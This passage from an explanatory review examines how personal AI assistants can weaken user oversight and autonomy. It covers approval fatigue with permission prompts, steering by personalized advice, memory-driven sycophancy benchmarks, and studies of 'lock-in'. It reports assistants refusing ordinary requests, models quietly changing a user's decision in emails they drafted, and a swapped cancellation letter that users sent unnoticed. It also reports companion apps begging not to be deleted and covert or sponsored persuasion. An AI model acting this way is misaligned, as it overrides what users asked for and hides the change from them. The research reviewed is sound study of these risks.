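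*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a later test that did measure this. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, as Bainbridge's argument would predict. An automated check caught 89% of the same commands, and keeping human review as well would have caught only six more.

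Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check. The testers were also working on an artificial project, where a disaster would not have harmed them, and they might have been more careful with their own files. But these caveats probably don't fully explain a miss rate of 86% on commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, but this is much weaker evidence, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of the commands were harmless. The same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, though some of those rejections are presumably requests for changes rather than corrections of mistakes. Perhaps people look harder at plans because they see them less often and know what they want from them, while they may have no opinion about the fortieth command in a row. If the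 pattern carries over to personal assistants, Ruth would do better reviewing one plan for answering Denver than thirty individual steps.

In October Anthropic announced that the automated check would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so it now matters beyond programming. Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm fails applies here, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The check looks for dangerous actions, not mistaken ones, so it might well let through a polite email that accepts the Denver offer at the wrong salary.

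### Drafts that sound like their user

A personal assistant may make errors harder to catch than an ordinary chatbot does, but this is an inference. The studies above tested people on flight simulators, puzzles, medical cases and code, and none compared how people check answers produced with and without personal context.

One reason to expect this is that the assistant can imitate its user's style. A clumsy or oddly formal sentence in a draft makes the writer slow down, and while she is fixing the tone she may notice that the date is wrong. If the assistant has learned to write as Ruth does, nothing in the draft sounds wrong to her and she may read past the mistake. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct, and recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Errors are less obvious in a fluent draft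 written in the user's own voice.

The other reason is that the user often has not read the sources. The students in Skitka and colleagues' study could look at their instruments, and Anthropic's testers could read the command. When Ruth's assistant summarizes forty messages, she can check the summary only by opening them, which is the work she wanted to avoid. She is especially exposed to errors of omission, because she might notice that a wrong statement looks odd, but nothing in the summary would show her that a message is missing.

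But Ruth also knows things about her own life that an outside reviewer would not. She would notice at once if a draft got her father's name wrong or thanked a colleague she dislikes, whereas most people don't know enough about tax law to check a chatbot's answer. Personal context could therefore make some errors easier to catch, mainly those about people and events she remembers well. It would help much less with an error about a pension clause in a contract that only the assistant has read.

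Researchers could plant errors in drafts and summaries, write some of these texts in each participant's own style and the rest in a neutral one, and give only some participants the original messages. Comparing how many errors each group caught would show whether a familiar style or not seeing the original messages made people miss more errors.

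## How an assistant's advice and suggestions change what users decide and believe

An assistant can change a user's decision without making any mistake. Suppose Ruth has a job offer in Denver but leans toward staying in Pittsburgh. Her assistant argues for Denver using only true facts, and she accepts the offer. Even careful checking of its work would have turned up no errors.

### Informing, persuading and steering

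The assistant informs Ruth if it tells her what the Denver salary is worth after tax, and persuades her if it argues that she should accept because her pay would rise faster there. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which relies on deception. An assistant can also steer Ruth without argument or deception, which means making one outcome more likely through what it selects and how it arranges it. For example, it might list Denver first, or have an acceptance letter ready but no refusal.

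Informing people can change their minds as much as persuading them. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested conversations with an AI about conspiracy theories. When the AI was not instructed to persuade and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, belief fell by 11.6 points, not detectably different from the drop when it tried to persuade. An AI that had to persuade without evidence reduced belief much less. But choosing facts as counterarguments is already partly persuasion, so the two are not sharply distinct.

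Decisions can also change while beliefs stay much the same. Gorodnichenko and Heil (*What Would Jeeves Do?*, 2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly assigned some of them to talk with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The AI generally recommended cutting back on spending. The conversations changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their uncertainty and their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged. People seem to have taken away the AI's recommendation without understanding the subject much better.

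### Why researchers use choices with no right answer

When someone follows a chatbot's correct answer to a puzzle, they may be deferring to it or they may have recognized that it is right. If several answers are defensible, researchers can get around this problem by choosing the AI's recommendation at random. The merits of the options then cannot explain why people move toward whichever one the AI happened to favor. For two options, A and B, the AI's influence is

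*P*(choose A | AI favors A) − *P*(choose A | AI favors B)

This is 0 if people ignore the AI and 1 if they always follow it.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, used this method in a trial for Anthropic. Fifty professional analysts worked through a dataset with an AI coding agent and then recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. Unknown to the analysts, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor for each of four decisions about the analysis. They chose the option the agent favored 86% of the time, so its influence was 0.86 − 0.14, or 0.72.

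A fifth coin flip determined which final recommendation the agent favored. This had a much smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. But by then the agent had already shaped the analysis. Its positions on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points and only 15% mentioned the agent.

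The agent was a coding tool, not a personal assistant, and it evidently did not need to know anything about the analysts' lives to influence them. Every option was defensible, so the trial cannot show that the analysts chose badly, and whether people lose anything by following good advice is a separate question.

### The stock-ranking experiment

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested whether personal context makes advice more influential. They asked 240 Americans with some experience of the stock market to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but appeared only as A, B and C, each with market data, an argument for investing and an argument against. Participants' first rankings included all six possible orders, so there was no obvious favorite.

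Each participant then discussed the stocks with GPT-5.4 for up to ten minutes and ranked them again. The researchers had assigned the AI one of the six rankings in rotation, regardless of what the participant thought, and told it to present that ranking as its own judgment. The AI always had the participant's first ranking and reasons, and it always presented its arguments in the same order and used the same evidence.

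The researchers varied two kinds of personalization independently. With style personalization, the AI matched its tone, punctuation and length of reply to the participant's personality, as measured by a questionnaire. With context personalization, it tied every reply to at least one fact about the participant's life, such as their job, age or income, and drew on their stated values. Sixty people got both kinds, sixty got only style personalization, sixty got only context personalization, and sixty got neither.

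To measure how far apart two rankings *x* and *y* are, Rahman and colleagues added up how many places each stock *s* had to move to get from one to the other:

*F*(*x*, *y*) = Σ |pos*ₓ*(*s*) − pos*ᵧ*(*s*)|

With three stocks, the total is 0, 2 or 4. Movement toward the AI is *F*(*r*₁, *a*) − *F*(*r*₂, *a*), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the participant's first and second rankings and *a* is the AI's. If the AI ranks the stocks A, B, C, a participant who first ranks them B, A, C starts with a total of 2, and scores 2 for movement if their second ranking matches the AI's.

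Among people whose AI used context personalization, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. Context personalization also roughly doubled the odds that someone would move further toward the AI's view (odds ratio 2.04, 95% CI 1.23 to 3.38). Participants noticed that the AI had influenced them more, but seven ratings of it showed no detectable change: the quality of its answers, whether its ranking was right, its intelligence, its likeability, two kinds of trust, and whether they would use it again.

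| Measure | Without context personalization | With context personalization |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement toward the AI's ranking (at most 4) | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Shift in willingness to invest, toward the AI's ranking (points) | 27.4 | 27.6 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Trusted the AI's performance (0–7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |

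A company that evaluates its assistant by asking users how much they like and trust it would have missed this effect. But the contrast between decisions and ratings is less clear than it looks, because a follow-up check could rule out only rating changes larger than 0.4 standard deviations, and users' movement toward the AI rose by only about 0.3.

The third row of the table is a more serious complication. Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to invest in each company. After the conversation, the AI's first choice had gained about 27 points relative to its last choice, whether or not the AI had used personal details. So the AI's arguments changed how attractive people found the stocks, but the personal details seem to have affected only how people ranked them. Perhaps those details led some people to accept the ranking on the screen without thinking any better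 of the stocks.

Style personalization had no statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests, but it may have made people less settled in their views. The published totals imply that 27% of people changed their ranking with neither kind of personalization, 43% with style alone, 55% with context alone and 63% with both. However, average movement toward the AI's views was no greater with style personalization than without it.

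People whose first ranking was further from the AI's moved further toward it, partly because they had more room to move. They also tended to think the AI's ranking was less accurate. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that skepticism does not protect people from influence. But these are trends across the whole group, so the people who moved may not have been the ones who thought the AI was wrong.

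### From stocks to real assistants

The AI in this experiment had participants' answers to a questionnaire they had just filled in, but no memory of earlier conversations. More importantly, its recommendation was fixed in advance, whereas a personal assistant uses information about the user to choose what to recommend. Suggesting a later start date to Ruth because of her father's operation would be better advice, as well as more persuasive. The experiment deliberately leaves out this benefit, so it cannot show whether personal context makes advice better or worse overall.

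It does isolate a real danger. Some of the personal details were relevant to investing. Age, for example, affects how long a person can wait for a return. But the AI would have used the same details to argue for any of the six rankings, so they can't have been good reasons for every ranking. Whoever controls an assistant's recommendations, such as its maker or an advertiser, could in principle have it use details of Ruth's life in the same way.

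It is uncertain how well this would work outside an experiment. The participants had no money at stake, were unfamiliar with the companies, and made their second choice immediately after the conversation. Ruth's assistant might be more persuasive because it can draw on two years of her mail. But Ruth cares far more about Denver than the participants did about Company B, and she can take longer to decide.

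### Why personal details add little in politics

Most research on personalized persuasion is about politics, where using personal details has usually made little difference to how persuasive messages are. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that four kinds of persuasive AI all changed people's attitudes, but found no evidence that tailoring messages to the individual worked much better than using one generic message. Rahman and colleagues cite larger studies of political conversations, which found that a model's training and instructions affected persuasion more than personalization did.

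Some evidence does suggest that having personal details makes an AI more persuasive. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, cite a debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 with personal details was much better than human opponents at increasing people's agreement. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the personal details from the effect of debating an AI instead of a person.

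Facts about the issue seem to matter more in persuading people than facts about the listener. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI persuaded people by providing information, the strategy that earlier research had found to be best. It changed opinions on British policy by 8.2 percentage points more than randomly chosen members of the public did.

This may also explain why personal details mattered more in the stock experiment. Ruth's age and her father's health affect whether she should move to Denver, but they add little to an argument about whether the country should build more nuclear power stations. If this explanation is right, the political studies are a poor guide to advice about users' own lives, which is what personal assistants mostly give. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of decision using the same AI and the same personal details.

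### Eight weeks of covert argument

In most persuasion experiments, researchers choose the topic and participants have to talk about it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when the topic has to come up naturally. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

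Eight weeks of covert argument changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation changed them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points on a question with two possible answers. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations.

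This does not contradict the stock experiment, since Velez and colleagues did not compare personalized arguments with generic ones. But one conversation influenced people a great deal in both experiments, while eight weeks of access to a chatbot with an agenda barely influenced them. The most likely explanation is that people encountered fewer arguments during the eight weeks. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets gives it few chances to discuss economic policy, whereas Rahman and colleagues' participants had to send at least five messages about the stocks.

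Having to hide its purpose probably also made the chatbot less persuasive. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose books with the help of a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles. About 61% chose a sponsored book when the chatbot could promote it freely, but only 41% did when it had to conceal that it was trying to persuade them. Finally, people have often held their political views for years, while participants in the stock experiment had formed their opinions a few minutes earlier.

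In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues that AI's persuasive power in experiments has not carried over to the real world. This is reassuring for politics, but less so for personal decisions, because users bring these up themselves. Ruth will probably discuss Denver with her assistant several times in two weeks and ask what it thinks. An assistant that starts conversations can also raise the subject in her morning briefing, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for an opening.

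### Suggestions inside a user's own sentences

An assistant can influence people's opinions even if they never ask for advice. Email programs and word processors offer to finish their users' sentences. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant that favored one side. Both their writing and their answers to a later survey moved toward the assistant's side.

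Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others have since extended that work. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants wrote about social issues while an assistant offered biased autocomplete suggestions. In a survey afterwards, those who had used the assistant held attitudes closer to its position. Most did not realize that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them.

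The suggestions also influenced people more than the same content did when they read it as static text. Williams-Ceci and colleagues infer that part of the effect comes from people working the AI's viewpoint into their own writing. This fits the idea that people come to believe what they have written themselves, but the comparison does not rule out other explanations, such as people paying closer attention to text that appears while they are writing.

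These suggestions were also covert, yet they changed people's opinions, so concealment alone is less likely to explain the tiny effect in the eight-week experiment. The writers had to think about the issue for the whole task, with suggestions appearing as they worked, while the chatbot users may hardly have discussed theirs. But the writers took the survey right after writing, so the shift in their opinions may not have lasted.

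### Whether warnings help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in their attitudes. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, this surprised Williams-Ceci because similar warnings had protected people from misinformation in earlier research.

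Warning people that a chatbot will try to persuade them has had mixed results in conversations. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were less persuaded on British political issues when they learned in advance that the chatbot intended to persuade them and saw its exact instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a short general warning helped. But in *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken its effect. In the book experiment, about 61% of people chose a sponsored title without disclosure, compared with 55.5% when they were told about the promotion and the sponsored titles were labeled, a difference that could be due to chance.

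Warnings may work better when people can tell which arguments came from the AI. A person who knows that a chatbot is promoting a particular view can discount what it tells them, but it is harder to know what to discount in a sentence that an autocomplete tool started and they finished. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this, but it would explain why the warnings failed completely when people wrote with autocomplete.

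None of these writing tools had personal context, and a personal assistant often writes the whole letter instead of finishing sentences. Having the whole letter written for her could weaken the effect, because Ruth would write less herself and be more like the people who only read the suggestions. But she would also edit and sign the letter, and perhaps defend it on the phone to Denver. If the assistant writes that she is "excited to lead a team again," she may delete the phrase, or leave it in and start to wonder whether it is true.

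## Assistants that agree with a remembered user or hold the user to past choices

Two years ago, Ruth told her assistant that she never wanted to manage people again. Suppose she now asks whether she would be any good at leading the inspection team. If the assistant says she is not cut out for management because she once seemed to think so, it is being sycophantic. It has given her own earlier view more weight than the evidence, such as how much she enjoys working with her two junior engineers. Suppose she then decides to take the job and asks for an acceptance letter, but the assistant writes that she would be glad to join the team in a technical role. This is lock-in, because the assistant has followed its idea of what she used to want instead of her current request.

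In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) calls lock-in a "temporal counterpoint to sycophancy" because lock-in favors who the user has been over what the user says now. But Ruth's case shows that a single note in an assistant's memory can lead to both lock-in and sycophancy.

It can be hard to tell where either failure begins. Suppose that last month Ruth enrolled in an evening course on contract law and told her assistant to stop her if she tried to quit. Today she asks it to email the college and withdraw her from the course. The assistant would be sycophantic if it told her that quitting is wise just because she seems to want to hear it, but not if it only wrote the email, since she isn't asking it to agree with anything.

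Refusing to write the email is not clearly lock-in either. Yang counts a refusal as lock-in only if the user has not authorized it, and Ruth authorized her assistant to get in her way. It would be lock-in if she had said nothing last month and the assistant had refused because it inferred from three abandoned courses that she gives up too easily.

### Agreement with real users' histories

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether models become more agreeable when they have information about the user. For about two weeks, 38 American college students used the researchers' chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behavior. Each account ended with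 a question such as "Was I wrong?", and the forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no indication that the user had done anything wrong.

Each model answered with no context, with a student's raw conversations, and with a short memory profile that a model had written from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with raw conversations (points) | Change with a memory profile (points) |
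|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The conflicts were not the students' own, so the profiles gave the models little reason to be more lenient. The personal details may not have mattered much. Three of the models became 5 to 15 points more sycophantic even when the researchers filled the context with artificial conversations unrelated to any user. Jain and colleagues suspect that much of the effect came from the instruction to personalize that came with each profile. If so, the wording of that instruction matters a great deal, and commercial assistants, whose instructions and memory systems the researchers could not test, might do better or worse.

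Two models explained policies to the students, with and without the students' conversations as context, and the students rated how close each explanation was to their own political views. By contrast with the earlier result, including the conversations made no detectable difference on average. The explanations moved toward a student's politics only when the model could infer them.

### Taking the user's belief out of the question

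Most tests of sycophancy put the user's opinion in the question. To isolate the effect of memory, researchers have to ask a neutral question and put the opinion only in the assistant's memory. Three benchmarks from 2026 do this.

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 4 to 16 statements about a user directly into a model's instructions, without using a memory system, then asked it a question whose answer should not depend on the user's beliefs. The median model of the 18 tested failed on 97.8% of the 200 sycophancy cases. GPT-5.2 did best, failing on 59%, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 87.5% and Gemini 3 Pro on all of them. Removing the memories substantially reduced the failures.

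These figures don't estimate how often users get a sycophantic answer, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then kept those that also made other models fail. They also asked each question three times and counted a case as failed if any answer was sycophantic. If the three answers are independent, a score of 59% could mean that anywhere from 26% to 59% of individual answers were sycophantic. Pulipaka and colleagues say that their sycophancy cases approximate the risk in real use, but this is hard to accept for cases chosen because they cause failures. The results do show that such failures are easy to find, and that being good at using memories does not prevent them. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, failed on only 4% of the cases in which it was supposed to use what it knew about the user.

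Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, test the whole process of writing and retrieving memories with a benchmark called MIST. In one of their simulated conversations, a user insists that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA, and the assistant explains that it pairs with thymine. A commercial memory product then extracts notes from the conversation. Finally, a model receives the notes and a neutral multiple-choice question about what adenine pairs with. The sycophancy rate is

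*S* = *P*(*y* = *b* | *y*₀ = *c*)

where *y* is the model's answer with the notes, *y*₀ its answer without any context, *c* the correct answer and *b* the wrong answer that fits the user's belief. The rate covers only questions that the model gets right on its own, so ignorance does not count as sycophancy.

For comparison, the model also answers with the full conversation instead of the notes. On science questions, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer 1.1% of the time with the full conversation and 2.6 to 3.7% with notes from the three memory products. On moral questions with a strong consensus about the right answer, it switched 5.7% of the time with the full conversation and 41.2% with notes from Mem0, the worst of the three. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates in the same comparison were 1.6% and 40.2%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, but the problem seems to come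 largely from the notes.

### Why notes can be worse than the full conversation

The full conversation contains both the user's mistake and the assistant's correction, but the notes often contain only the mistake. On the moral questions, Mem0 extracted an average of 1.3 notes per conversation, about 47 tokens in all, mainly from what the user had said.

Bensal and colleagues checked this explanation by changing how the simulated assistant behaved. When it challenged the user's moral view instead of supporting it, the sycophancy rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, a product whose notes also capture the assistant's side of the conversation. The rate with Mem0 hardly changed, from 43.7% to 42.1%, but it fell to 6.9% when the user gave in and admitted the mistake. So Mem0 did record a correction when it came from the user.

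Labeling text as memories also made models more likely to repeat the user's wrong answers. With the full conversation as plain text, models gave the user's wrong answer to 12.6% of the moral questions. The rate was 21.4% when the researchers presented the same conversation as a set of memories, and 31.2% when they used actual extracted notes. Perhaps the label works as an instruction to act on the text, which would fit Jain and colleagues' suspicion about the instruction to personalize.

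MIST probably exaggerates the problem in one respect. Each memory store held notes from a single conversation that was entirely about the user's mistake. Ruth's assistant has two years of notes on everything from pensions to restaurants, and it might never retrieve the misleading one. But if it does, she won't see the old conversation beside the answer and may not realize that the assistant is repeating her own opinion.

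Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, found that extracting memories does not always lead to more sycophancy than supplying the full dialogue. Their benchmark includes factual questions on which a remembered belief or preference should not affect the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave sycophantic answers to 18.7% of these without memory, 32.7% with the full dialogue, and between 32.0% and 42.7% with seven ways of storing and retrieving memories. Mem0, which did badly on MIST's moral questions, was no worse here than the full dialogue. One possible reason is that the misleading information comes up in passing in these dialogues and is not argued over, so the full history may contain less that would correct it.

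MemSyco-Bench also tests what happens after users change their minds. When given the full dialogue, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed an outdated preference in 16.3% of cases, compared with 41.4% with Mem0 and 48.6% with a system called LightMem. In tests with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, LightMem retrieved only the old preference about 71% of the time. Another system, A-Mem, retrieved both preferences almost every time, but the model still got only 24% of these cases right, so better retrieval alone would not have helped much there.

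Asking the assistant whether it is sure may not help users catch such mistakes. When Xiang and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, average performance fell by about 10 to 28 points, depending on the memory system. The question seems to have made the model more likely to rely on what it had stored.

### What agreement does to people

Unlike these benchmarks, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how people act on an AI's answers, in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person an AI that endorsed their behavior or one that disapproved of it.

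Those who got the endorsing AI rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people only imagined being in a conflict. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received the disapproving response apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the endorsing one. The endorsing responses were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain these effects.

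People rated the AI that endorsed their actions as better and more trustworthy, and said they were 13% more likely to return to it. They also had trouble recognizing the flattery, partly because it sounded neutral. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. A model replied that these actions, "while unconventional," seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

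These experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may be due to criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues explain the omission by saying that people often took responses meant to be neutral as approval. How often an AI should agree is also debatable. The 11 models they tested endorsed the writer's behavior in 51% of cases in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. But in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, their reply to a letter in *Science*, they accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, editor and assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each.

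The preference for agreement is a concern with personal assistants because companies want users to come back. Shaoshuai Meng, who wrote the letter, calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of training on signals from users, in a passage quoted by Simanaitis Says (2026). The experiments used an AI without memory, so they cannot show whether remembered details make flattery more convincing. Memory could even help a user understand the other person in a dispute. If Ruth falls out with her brother over who will look after their father, her assistant can read his emails as well as hers and could describe his side of the argument.

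### Reports of assistants that would not let go

Yang studied lock-in in three ways, starting with complaints. Yang searched Reddit, Hacker News, app reviews and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, and found 118 usable reports of assistants that brought up a user's history or interfered with what the user wanted. In one, a user asked for one more image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the pictures the user had already tried that day, noted that there had been several "final" attempts, called the requests procrastination and refused to help. Another assistant refused a technical request because the user had earlier mentioned sleeping badly.

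In other reports, some companion apps begged users not to delete them, and some role-playing systems wrote that the user's character had decided to stay after the user had chosen to leave. These reports show that people run into such behavior, but not how often, because users post about assistants that annoy them and Yang searched for exactly these complaints. A companion app may also have commercial reasons to keep its users, unrelated to any mistaken picture of them.

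### Six models and a change of mind

Yang then tested six models in a controlled setting. A simulated executive had removed a senior engineer named Alex and discussed the decision with the model for ten rounds. In some runs, the executive defended the decision throughout or wavered but stood by it, then asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In others, the executive came to regret the decision, then asked for an announcement ruling out Alex's return. When five of the models received these requests with no earlier conversation, they fulfilled all 130.

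In another scenario, a founder spent ten rounds working through concerns about taking a company public, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. Some models wrote an email saying the plan to go public was only paused or delayed.

| Model | Wrote the message about Alex (of 45) | Wrote the board email as asked (of 15) | Changed the decision in the email | Withheld the email |
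|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the board email) | 45 | 0 | 13 | 2 |

OpenAI's models appeared perfectly obedient in the first test but never wrote the email the founder wanted. Even in the first test, 36% of the messages that models delivered contained unrequested changes, mostly apologies and other conciliatory language. When the executive later asked for the model's opinion, nearly every response took a position based on the earlier conversation, so the models differed more in how they acted on a view than in whether they had one.

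Not everything in the table is a failure. The executive reversed a major decision without giving a reason, and a good human assistant might well have asked what had changed. Of the 41 times Claude withheld the message about Alex, it did this or something similar in 38 and refused outright in three. That could be tiresome, but the executive would at least know about the disagreement, whereas a founder who skims the board email and sends it may not find out until the board replies.

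### The letter that said something else

Yang's third study tested what people do when this happens. The 360 participants imagined that they had invested $10,000 in a startup. They worked with an AI assistant to write and send a letter urging others to invest too. Then the lead investor withdrew $6,000. All of the participants chose to withdraw their whole investment, signed a statement explaining why, and told the assistant to write a letter canceling it.

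The assistant followed a script that differed between six randomly assigned groups. In one group it simply wrote the letter. In three others it first challenged the decision, and in two of those it did so by bringing up the earlier work on the startup. In the fifth it asked whether the participant wanted to hear its view. In the last it presented a letter that kept the investment pending instead of canceling it, and did not mention the change.

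| What the assistant did | Sent any letter | Sent a cancellation | Finally said they wanted to suspend, not cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter as asked | 88.3% | 88.3% | 43.3% |
| Questioned the decision, quoting the user's own main reason for investing | 46.8% | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Questioned the decision without citing the history | 55.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Asked whether to give its view | 60.7% | 60.7% | 57.4% |
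| Openly resisted, citing the history | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Substituted a suspension letter | 86.7% | 11.7% | 70.0% |

In the last group, 45 of the 60 people (75.0%) sent the suspension letter. Eleven of those 45 said afterwards that they had wanted to cancel.

Counting completed tasks would not have revealed the swap, since 52 of 60 people sent a letter when the assistant substituted its own, compared with 53 of 60 when it did as it was told. User ratings would not have revealed it either, because participants found the assistant that swapped the letter no more inclined to question their decision than the obedient one. Judging by completed tasks would even have favored the swapping assistant over those that objected openly, whose users completed far fewer tasks but sent only letters that said what they had asked for. To detect the swap, an evaluator has to compare the letter with the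 instruction, which Yang calls checking for "faithful enactment".

The 11 people who still wanted to cancel are weaker evidence than they seem. When the assistant obeyed, 53 of 60 people sent a cancellation, but 26 of the 60 then said they wanted to suspend, so at least 19 sent a letter that did not match their final answer. Evidently many participants were unsure what they wanted, or changed their minds after sending the letter. The drop in cancellations from 88.3% to 11.7% is better evidence, because it shows that most people sent whatever letter the assistant presented.

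It is less clear that memory had much to do with it. People would presumably be just as likely to miss a swapped letter whatever the assistant's reason for swapping it. Quoting participants' earlier reasons back to them also had no detectable effect on sending beyond that of questioning the decision. According to the six-model test, the history does explain why an assistant would make the swap. But that history was one long conversation, and whether notes stored over months have the same effect is still untested.

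Other reasons for caution are that the money was imaginary and that participants could ask for changes to the letter but not edit it themselves. Yang, the only author, selected the user reports alone and settled the cases where two AI judges disagreed about whether a model had altered a message. The supporting materials are under embargo, so others cannot yet check them. But Yang registered the experiment's design in advance, and including 125 people excluded after a technical problem lowers the share who sent a cancellation only from 11.7% to 11.2%. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size in real life, where people can edit the letter and have their own money at stake, is much less certain.

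### Users who want to be held to their word

Some people want their assistant to resist them. One of Yang's reports came from a programmer who wanted to learn and so had told an assistant, at the start of a project, not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code anyway, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. An assistant that always obeyed the latest instruction couldn't help someone stick to a plan. In the experiment, 37 of the 61 people whom the assistant asked for permission chose to hear its view.

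This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an assistant should always follow the user's current instruction, but it supports resistance only when the user has asked for it, as the programmer had by setting the rule and the user who wanted one more picture had not. It also doesn't settle how much resistance a user has asked for. When Ruth told her assistant to stop her from quitting the law course, she might have meant that it should remind her why she enrolled, make her wait a day, or refuse however often she asked. If her assistant can't tell which, a reminder is the safest choice, because it does her little harm if she meant something stronger and leaves her free to quit if she didn't.

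She was also probably thinking of a tired evening after work, not a job offer in Denver, but her assistant may no longer have that context. If it stored only "Ruth wants to be stopped from quitting the course", it has kept the request without the circumstances, much as Mem0 kept users' mistakes without the corrections. It could then follow its record correctly and still refuse her in a situation that her request probably wasn't meant to cover.

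## How memory narrows the options one user is shown

Preference narrowing involves no flattery or refusal. For example, Ruth's assistant leaves the inspection job off her list because of her old remark about managing people. Everything on the list is sensible, so she has nothing to object to.

Every assistant that personalizes leaves things out, and users mostly want it to. An omission therefore counts as narrowing only if the missing option would have been useful to this user for this request.

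When a vegetarian asks for dinner recipes, an assistant that remembers her diet can leave out roast chicken without hiding anything she would eat, though she might want the recipe if she is cooking for guests who eat meat. But if the assistant offers only lentil curries because she once praised one, she won't see other vegetarian dishes she might have liked.

Suppose a programmer who writes cloud software in Python asks an assistant which language a school should teach beginners. Python is a good answer, but the programmer's own habits are no reason to recommend it, since someone else will be taking the class. If the assistant recommends Python every time and never mentions Scratch or JavaScript, the programmer misses useful options even though the recommendation is sound. Checking whether each answer is good would not detect this narrowing, so researchers have to compare the range of answers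 with and without memory.

### Ten answers to the same question

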